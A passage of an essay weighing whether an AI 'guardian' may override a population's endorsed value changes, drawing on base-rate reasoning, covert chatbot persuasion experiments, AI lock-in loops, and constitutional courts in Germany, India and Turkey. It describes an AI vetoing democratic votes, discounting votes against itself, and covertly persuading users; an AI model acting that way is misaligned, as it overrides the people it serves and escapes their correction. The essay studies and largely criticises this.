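To find out whether something changed people's attitudes, researchers usually look for similar people it didn't affect. When a whole country has changed, there may be nobody like that left. The 15 per cent of voters who still value self-government lived through the same sixty years as everyone else. A researcher might find that they are more stubborn or read more history, but this would explain why they held out, not why the country changed.

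Epidemiologists know a version of this problem. *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* credits Geoffrey Rose with the point that differences within a population usually have different causes from differences between populations. Rose imagined a country where everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day. Doctors who studied only that country would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking could not explain why one person got it and another didn't.

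A guardian could compare the voters with people abroad, but other countries differ in many ways and may have adopted the same AI systems. If the guardian's authority covered the whole world, there would be no outside country to use for comparison.

A population's values can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a quarter of the people born before the elections lost their effect never cared about self-government, and nobody born afterwards ever has. Once the younger group makes up 80 per cent of the population, 85 per cent of people will not care about self-government (the younger 80 per cent, plus a quarter of the remaining 20). No one has adapted in Elster's sense, because the younger people never held the old value and the older people have kept their views. To object to the shift, the guardian would have to say that the young should have inherited a value they didn't,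 which is an objection to their education.

Societies have often improved in this way. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work similarly. If so, a guardian that treated each generation's departure from its parents' values as damage would block one of the main ways people escape their parents' mistakes.

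The older values may also have an unjust history. Many states that taught citizens to be ready to die also conscripted them and punished those who refused. Many countries that celebrated self-government denied it to women, and some also denied it to slaves. If injustice in a value's history gives it an autonomy deficit, the values people held before the shift probably have deficits too. The guardian can't restore a country to a time when its values were free of such influences, because there probably never was one.

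### Why start from the earlier values?

If the earlier values were no purer than the later ones, the guardian needs some other reason to treat them as the baseline. One possible reason is that the founders held them and authorised the guardian to protect them. But after sixty years most of the founders are dead, and the people who live with the guardian's decisions never authorised it.

Another reason is that the founders, unlike the young, had lived with working elections. On Mill's reasoning, people who have tried two ways of life are the best judges between them. But the founders had never lived under competent AI government, so the best judges would be the oldest citizens, who have known both. If most of them still wanted real elections back, that would be useful evidence, though they might simply be attached to what they grew up with.

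Caution is a better reason to intervene, because a country that abandons self-government may find it very hard to recover. It makes sense to be sure before going ahead, which supports a delay. But a delay only keeps the earlier values in place temporarily. It doesn't show that they should prevail if people still reject them when it ends.

Finnveden and colleagues propose ways to tell whether an AI system's values have drifted or it has responded properly to new information. One sign of drift is that its conclusions plainly contradict its original instructions. Another is that an earlier, less informed version of the system, given a short, accurate summary of the new conclusions, would be confident that they broke a rule it never wanted broken. Conclusions that depend on the order in which the system heard the arguments are also suspect.

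These checks make sense for keeping an AI loyal to a fixed goal, but they work badly for judging societies. The voters' great-grandparents would be horrified to hear that their descendants had given up self-government. The soldiers' great-grandparents would be just as horrified to hear that their descendants would not die for their country, and a slaveholding society would have been horrified by a summary of abolition. The check measures how far people have moved, but not whether they were right to move. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could suppress changes that come from reflection and learning, and that an institution could keep even incoherent values stable by preventing philosophical progress.

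People might also go along with this for a long time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant earns its user's trust by fitting their known values well. The user then relies on it more, and its influence holds them to the values it learned at the start. A guardian that competently defended a country's founding values might earn similar trust, and citizens would have less and less practice at noticing when it was wrong.

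### How often would it be wrong?

Suppose these problems are solved and the guardian has a very good test for inauthentic endorsement, one that classifies 90 per cent of both authentic and inauthentic cases correctly. If 10 of every 100 value shifts that people endorse are inauthentic, the test will catch 9 of them but also wrongly flag 9 of the 90 authentic ones. The guardian will therefore override 18 shifts, half of them by mistake.

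This happens because authentic shifts are much more common, so a small error rate among them produces as many false alarms as correct detections. The table shows the results for 1,000 shifts using other invented figures.

| Inauthentic shifts | How often the test is right | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Share of overrides that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
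| 100 | 99% | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 300 | 90% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 98 | 84% |

The guardian could be justified in acting even if it is often mistaken. If half of its overrides are mistaken, overriding is still worthwhile on average when letting an inauthentic shift through does more harm than blocking an authentic one. But someone would have to compare those harms, and either mistake could be terrible, such as blocking the abolition of slavery for a century or letting a tyrant abolish free speech.

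The 90 per cent figure is also much harder to justify than it looks. To measure a medical test's accuracy, researchers compare its results with those of a reference test, ideally one that is always right. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) explains that when the reference test makes errors, the comparison gives only the new test's "apparent" accuracy. Suppose a panel of judges serves as the reference for the guardian, and the panel is wrong about 20 per cent of shifts. A guardian that always agreed with the panel would appear 100 per cent accurate when it was really 80 per cent accurate, and a perfect guardian would appear only 80 per cent accurate.

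*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways to evaluate medical tests when the perfect reference is missing or doesn't exist. Some methods correct for a reference test whose error rates are known, and others combine several imperfect tests. But doctors roughly agree on what they are looking for. Whether a patient has Alzheimer's disease is a matter of fact, and a pathologist can check by examining the brain after death. People who agree on every fact about the voters can still disagree about whether the new value is authentic, so there is nothing comparable to examine later.

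Sharma and colleagues had a smaller version of this difficulty with their classifier of conversations with Claude. Its severity ratings exactly matched a human labeler's 74 per cent of the time, but the researchers could not find any conversations in which the AI had actually distorted someone's values. They therefore could not tell how many such cases the classifier would miss.

A guardian would have even less to learn from. It might face only a handful of major value shifts in a century, so it could take thousands of years to collect the 100 cases in the calculation. If it blocked a shift, nobody would find out how the country would have fared otherwise.

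### Getting used to the veto

The guardian might try to learn from how people respond to its decisions. Suppose it blocks the voters' revision. Most of them are angry at first, but ten years later most say the guardian was probably right. The guardian could take this as proof that their endorsement of the revision had been shallow.

Laurin's research on rationalization suggests another explanation. If people warm to a veto as they warmed to a bottle ban and a new president, some will come to accept it whether or not it was correct. Such effects are often small, and people sometimes resist instead. Nobody has studied people living under a guardian, so this is only a prediction from how people behave in other situations.

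Anger might not help the voters either, because a guardian that already believes someone has manipulated them can treat their anger as another sign of manipulation. People might also stop proposing revisions that they expect it to block. The guardian would then see few complaints and think the country was contented, much as an observer might have taken silence about the polluted air in Gary, Indiana, for consent.

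*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop in ordinary chatbots, which learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce them in conversation, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. It predicts that a population could eventually converge on false beliefs this way, and reports some evidence of the loop in real use. A guardian that updated its view of people's authentic values after years of vetoes would be learning partly from the effects of those vetoes.

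If the guardian refused to count the voters' approval of powerless elections as consent, then to be consistent it would also have to distrust their acceptance of its veto. In both cases, the voters came to approve of something they couldn't change.

### What a conversation can change

A guardian would probably also give its reasons when citizens asked why it had blocked their vote. A large recent experiment gives some idea of how much those reasons could change their minds.

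Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 American voters using a chatbot they had built. After a four-week introduction, they randomly divided the voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

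The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion's effect was equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and the conversation's effect was equivalent to a shift of 21 points.

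Hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. But people whose earlier chats suggested they would give it more openings heard over twice as many arguments as those expected to give the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

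These results make it less likely that someone could secretly change a whole country's values just by altering a popular chatbot's instructions, though they don't rule it out. The experiment lasted weeks, not decades, and Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training. But they chose an issue on which they expected people's views to be easy to move, so deeply held values might shift even less.

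The open conversation is closer to what a guardian would do, since citizens would come to it wanting to discuss the subject on which it disagreed with them. Some of the effect would probably fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. In a follow-up to one of them, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. At that rate a shift of 21 points would shrink to about 8, though this is only a rough guide because the issues were different.

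Moral judgments may be open to the same kind of influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that participants became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, and that these shifts lasted at least two weeks. The study had only 53 participants, so the size of its effects is uncertain.

If the voters came to accept the veto after talking to the guardian, they might have heard good arguments, or the guardian might just be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people best when they supplied plenty of facts and evidence, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. So the voters' change of mind would not, by itself, show that their judgment had improved.

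### A population that cannot vote its way out

The case for overriding is strongest when someone has deliberately made a population approve of its own subjection. MacAskill thinks a dictator with access to AGI might not need to spy on anyone, because citizens would support the regime by design. Most new beings would probably be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences, and it might become possible to choose human children's preferences too. No citizen would then want to vote the dictator out, even in a free election, and a guardian that always deferred to endorsement would help keep the dictator in power.

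Supporters of a guardian can add that if it wrongly blocks a change, people who want the change can keep asking for it. But if it wrongly allows a ruler to teach people not to value freedom, they will not ask for their freedom back. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill accepts that we may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and calls this the lock-in paradox.

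The two mistakes differ less than they seem to, because people who get used to a veto may also stop asking. A more serious objection, which Hanson raises in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, is that any central power strong enough to keep a society deliberating may also be strong enough to freeze its values. A guardian would need the power to defeat a ruler whom the majority supported. If the guardian's test were wrong, people could not vote it out, because it would discount votes against it.

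Congress discounted the votes of Utah's women in much the same way, but it could change its mind and its members could lose their seats. The women regained the vote nine years later, when Utah became a state. A guardian designed to last might repeat a similar mistake for centuries. Even if its diagnosis were correct, that would not settle whether it had the right to overrule people, just as being right that a woman should eat more does not settle whether an official may overrule her.

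The case for overriding seems much stronger in the dictator's country than in the voters'. If a dictator had designed citizens to be obedient, investigators might find the plans, and people with very different values could agree that nobody should do this to anyone. Similarly, Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot says, so outside auditors could detect it. Investigators would find no such plans in the voters' country. The guardian could show that officials had let the elections become powerless without asking anyone, but the voters already know that and don't mind. To overrule them, the guardian would have to rely on its own judgment that self-government is worth wanting.

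## Which limits could keep a guardian from enforcing its own values?

Some courts already have a power like the guardian's. They can strike down a constitutional amendment even when elected representatives have passed it by the required majority. Judges in Germany, India and Turkey have used this power in very different ways.

### Germany

The people who wrote Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, remembered that Hitler had gained dictatorial powers through a two-thirds vote in parliament. Two thirds of each chamber can amend the Basic Law, but under Article 79(3), in the English text on Legislationline, amendments are "inadmissible" if they affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

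In two well-known cases, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court narrowed an amendment instead of striking it down. One concerned a 1968 amendment that let the state intercept people's letters and phone calls without telling them. The court upheld it in 1970 by five votes to three. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Klass and Others v. Germany*, the German court struck down only the part of the accompanying statute that ruled out telling people even when this would do no harm. Geller, v. Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) dissented, arguing that the amendment plainly allowed the state never to tell people, and that judges could not make it valid by giving it a milder reading.

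The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) reviewed a constitutional amendment that let the police bug homes to investigate particularly serious crimes. The judges held that human dignity protects a core of private life, such as intimate talk with one's family, which the state may not enter however serious the crime. They upheld the amendment by reading this limit into it, but found parts of the accompanying statute unconstitutional and gave parliament until 30 June 2005 to correct them. Two of the eight judges thought the amendment itself was void, because nobody can tell whether a conversation is intimate without listening to it.

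In both cases the court enforced a value that the constitution names, and most of parliament's decision survived. The guarantee also restrains representatives more than it restrains the people. In *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court allowed Germany to approve the treaty. But it said that joining a European federal state would require a new constitution, because the people had never authorised their representatives to give up the core of the present one. On this view, Germans could still decide to give it up themselves.

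### India

India's constitution has no clause like Article 79(3). In 1973, in a case brought by Kesavananda Bharati, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament could not alter the constitution's "basic structure". The court's later judgment in *I.R. Coelho (Dead) by LRs. v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2007) recounts that the judges upheld most of what parliament had done but struck down a provision that stopped courts from checking whether a law really served its stated social policy. The lawyer T. R. Andhyarujina, whose book is discussed in *The Wire*, doubted that a majority had adopted the doctrine.

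In June 1975 a lower court set aside Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament because of corrupt practices. While her appeal was pending, parliament amended the constitution to make her election valid regardless of any court ruling. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine and struck down that provision. In 1976, during a state of emergency, parliament passed another amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question how it used that power.

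The Supreme Court of India's *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (1980) rejected both claims. The judges reasoned that the constitution had given parliament a limited power of amendment, and that the holder of a limited power cannot use it to remove its limits. Of the three countries' examples, this is the clearest case of a court protecting a procedure, because without judicial review nobody could have enforced the limits on amendment.

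In the same judgment, the court also enforced values. The 1976 amendment had shielded laws with social aims from challenge under the rights to equality and basic freedoms. The majority thought this destroyed the balance between individual rights and social goals, which they considered part of the basic structure. Reasonable people can disagree about where that balance lies, and the judges had no written list of what parliament could not change. They decide case by case, asking what place a feature has in the constitution, what it is for, and what would happen to the constitution without it. Parliament can still change some rights under the doctrine. In 1978 it demoted the right to property from a fundamental right to an ordinary legal one.

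### Turkey's headscarf amendments

Turkey's constitution dates from 1982, when the country was under military rule. Article 2 makes the republic secular. Orucu's *The Constitutional Court of Turkey* quotes Article 4, under which the first three articles "shall not be amended nor shall their amendment be proposed".

In February 2008, Turkey's parliament voted overwhelmingly to amend the constitution's articles on equality and the right to education. Human Rights Watch's *Turkey* (2008) explains that neither amendment mentioned headscarves, but parliament wanted to let women wear them at universities. Two opposition parties asked the Constitutional Court to annul the changes. The court's rapporteur advised the judges to dismiss the case because they could review only whether parliament had followed the right procedure.

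The judges annulled the amendments anyway, by nine votes to two, according to Bianet's *Constitutional Court Revokes The Headscarf Amendment*. The constitution allowed them to review only an amendment's form, but it also forbade anyone to propose a change to secularism. This let them judge content, because they could treat an amendment that undermined secularism as one that parliament had no right to propose, and therefore as defective in form.

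JURIST's *Turkish Constitutional Court publishes decision on headscarf ban* (2008) quotes the judges' objection that ending the ban would indirectly alter the republic's basic features and make them "nonfunctional". Bianet's *Headscarf May Become Means of Pressure* reports their fear that people might feel forced to wear a headscarf. This legitimate concern about consent resembles one of the arguments for the French bans. But the Turkish ban already put pressure on women who wanted to wear a headscarf, since they had to choose between their religion and a degree.

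Roznai and Yolcu (2012), in *An unconstitutional constitutional amendment*, agree with the court that parliament's amending power is limited. But they argue that the judges could review only procedure, and that the amendments didn't infringe secularism anyway. Of the three courts, Turkey's seems to have gone furthest in enforcing its own reading of a value.

The practical effect lasted only a few years. The prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, suggested limiting the court's powers, and a 2010 referendum enlarged the court. Universities largely stopped enforcing the ban around the same time. In *Tuğba Arslan* (2014), Turkey's Constitutional Court held that a family court had violated a lawyer's religious freedom by refusing to let her appear in a headscarf. The Constitutional Court relied on the narrow ground that no statute forbade the headscarf, and said its own earlier headscarf rulings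 could not substitute for a statute.

The three courts asked what parliament had the power to do, which they could answer without deciding how anyone had come to hold a value. None of them overrode people because their endorsement was inauthentic. They also blocked decisions made by representatives, not the result of a referendum. A guardian that set aside the popular vote in the invented voters' country would be claiming more authority than any of these courts did.

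### Binding oneself in advance

A guardian's defenders might reply that the people it overrules agreed to this in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tie him tighter. They seem to respect his autonomy by disobeying him, because he foresaw that the song would change what he wanted.

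In psychiatry, a patient who is well can use an advance directive to set out how she wants doctors to treat her in a future crisis. A self-binding directive also asks them to go ahead even if she objects at the time. Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder about self-binding directives, and 82 per cent endorsed them. Most of those who endorsed them said that illness distorted their thinking. But they were judging a proposal, so their answers don't show how they would feel after doctors had used a directive against them.

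Research on compulsory treatment in general gives a rough idea of how many patients later come to agree with it. Priebe and colleagues (2010) followed patients admitted to hospital against their will in eleven European countries. After three months, the proportion who thought the admission had been right ranged from 46 to 86 per cent across the countries. Some of these patients may have got used to what had happened, but others had recovered and could see that they had been ill. Many patients still thought the admission was wrong, and a directive might not have changed their minds.

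A self-binding directive is easiest to defend when the patient has been ill before and knows how her illness affects her judgment. It binds the person who signed it, and she can revoke it when the episode ends. A country that appoints a guardian has none of these advantages. Its founders can only guess how AI government will change people, their descendants' new outlook will not pass as an episode does, and most of those descendants never agreed to the guardian.

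Thomas Jefferson raised the problem of later generations in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and calculating that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that the living benefit from what the dead have built and can inherit obligations along with it. His reply is a good defence of a constitution that people can amend, but a much weaker defence of a guardian that can stop them from amending it.

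Each generation could vote on whether to keep the guardian. But voters who had been manipulated might well remove it just when its founders most wanted it in place. If the guardian could ignore that vote, the later generation would not really have consented.

The computer scientist Edward Chang uses Odysseus as a model for AI systems. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes a layer of controls above an AI system that would determine which goals the system may pursue. People could revise the controls through a "value revision channel". The channel would also allow value binding, which protects some rules against a future person or institution that will predictably be captured, as Odysseus is by the Sirens' song.

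Chang would test an authority's legitimacy by asking whether it followed the proper procedure, is still accountable in substance, and shows signs of capture. The test works best when someone has done the capturing. A dictator who had designed citizens to obey would probably fail on accountability, even after winning an election. But nobody captured the voters who are content with powerless elections, so the guardian could count their contentment as a sign of capture only if it already thought they were wrong to be content.

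Chang admits that the test doesn't settle every case and that it assumes people can identify legitimate government, which is hard when an institution may have been captured. The proposal also has no formulas or experiments yet. It may be most useful for rules that bind an AI system's own operators. If a company promises not to weaken its model's safety rules under commercial pressure, the promise binds the people who make it, among others, and they can say in advance what pressure they fear.

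### From publishing a doubt to a veto

A guardian could do many things short of a veto. The table compares seven responses by the defect in consent each might help with (threats, false beliefs, a lack of good options or a distorted preference) and by what would be lost if the consent was sound.

| Response | Defect it might help with | Cost if the guardian is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish its doubts | Any of the four, if people look into the matter themselves | People lose some trust in a sound decision |
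| Supply information | False beliefs | Small, unless its persuasion changes the result |
| Restore lost options and ask again | Lack of options, and preferences that adapted to the lack | Expense, and disruption of an arrangement people like |
| Delay | Threats that will pass, and false beliefs that debate may correct | People wait for a change they were right to want |
| Require a second vote | Pressure or false beliefs at the time of the first vote | Opponents get another chance to block a sound change |
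| Refuse to enforce | Threats or fraud by those who gain from the change | People must make the change without systems they rely on |
| Veto | Any defect that people can't correct themselves | People lose a sound change, perhaps permanently |

Even a guardian that only supplied information could decide a close referendum, since one open conversation with a chatbot can shift opinion considerably. Publishing its evidence and letting its critics answer in the same place would be safer.

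Restoring options is the best response to an adapted preference. The guardian could ask the voters' country to give some towns real elections for ten years and then repeat the national vote. Citizens who still preferred AI government would at least have tried both, like Elster's labourer who goes back to the farm. This is close to Khader's advice to aid workers. However, the soldiers' old option was war, and nobody should start a war to test their preference.

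How much harm a delay does depends on what people are waiting for. Delaying a new flag by five years would hardly matter, but delaying the abolition of slavery that long would keep people enslaved for five more years. So a guardian should not assume that waiting is the cautious choice.

Article 77 of the German Basic Law, which covers ordinary laws, offers a model for a second vote. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, can object to a bill that doesn't need its consent. A majority of the members of the Bundestag, the main chamber, can then overrule the objection, but if two thirds of the Bundesrat objected, the Bundestag needs two thirds as well. A guardian with this kind of power could make people think again, but they would have the last word. A second vote won't detect a distorted preference, though, because the same upbringing will shape both votes.

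Refusing to enforce a change may differ little from vetoing it in a country where AI systems run the courts, the tax office and the police, even if people are still free to carry out the change themselves.

Chang similarly suggests that in hard cases the system could suspend an action, ask for a further audit, take a reversible holding step, refer the matter to others or refuse. Preferring reversible steps makes sense, but it doesn't remove the main difficulty. The mild responses work well for threats and false beliefs, which people can usually recognise once they are free and informed. Only the strong responses are sure to stop a change that people endorse because of a distorted preference. A guardian is least able to diagnose that defect, so it would have the weakest evidence in the cases where it used the most force.

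### Rules for the guardian

One way to restrain a guardian is to make it apply the same test to old values as to new ones. If it rejects a revision because an unjust upbringing shaped people's support for it, it must also ask what shaped their parents' support for the existing rule. Turkey's secularism clause might do badly on this test, since a military regime produced the constitution that contains it. If both the old and the new value fail, the guardian has no reason to prefer the old one and should let the vote stand. But a guardian whose designers shared the old values may not notice what is wrong with those values.

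Another limit could require the guardian to state its moral premises. In the voters' country it would have to say, for example, that people ought to govern themselves even if AI systems govern better. Citizens could argue with that claim more easily than with a bare statement that their endorsement is inauthentic. But stating a premise doesn't settle how to apply it. All eight German judges in the bugging case agreed that human dignity was inviolable, yet they disagreed about whether the amendment violated it. The guardian might also block a majority of citizens even if they rejected its premise.

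A right of appeal to human judges would let people correct some of the guardian's mistakes, but choosing the judges is difficult. If they come from the population whose endorsement the guardian distrusts, it may decide that their judgment is compromised too. If it can disqualify them on that ground, the appeal is worthless. The rules would therefore have to forbid the guardian from ruling on the judges' fitness, even though the judges will sometimes share the public's mistakes.

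Finally, every override could expire after a fixed time, perhaps five years, unless a panel of humans voted to renew it. People who wanted the blocked change would then not have to persuade the guardian, and a mistaken override would do limited harm. But expiry doesn't help those who suffer in the meantime, and a patient dictator could wait five years. People may also stop asking for the change before the override expires, so the change should take effect automatically unless they vote against it.

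Careful drafting is not enough, because someone has to interpret these rules. If citizens propose a slightly reworded revision after an override expires, the guardian might call it a new proposal and block it for another five years. Turkey's judges were supposed to review only the form of constitutional amendments, but they found a way to review their content.

The Indian court's argument in *Minerva Mills* also applies to a guardian. If a guardian with limited power decides where the limits lie, it can make that power unlimited. The same objection applies to the Indian judges, who in 2007 called their court the "ultimate interpreter" of the constitution in a judgment that also said nobody can be the sole judge of their own powers. In practice, the judges are restrained because they retire at 65 and later judges can overrule them, as the judges of 1973 overruled a decision from 1967. A guardian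 built to last, with the original copy kept to check its successors, would not have that restraint.

It would be better for people to interpret the rules, and for the guardian to have no power to discount their interpretation. A serious drawback is that the guardian could not save a population if its ruler had designed people to obey, because the people interpreting the rules would side with the ruler. The guardian could still reduce this risk by publishing evidence of the ruler's plans while some people still objected to them.
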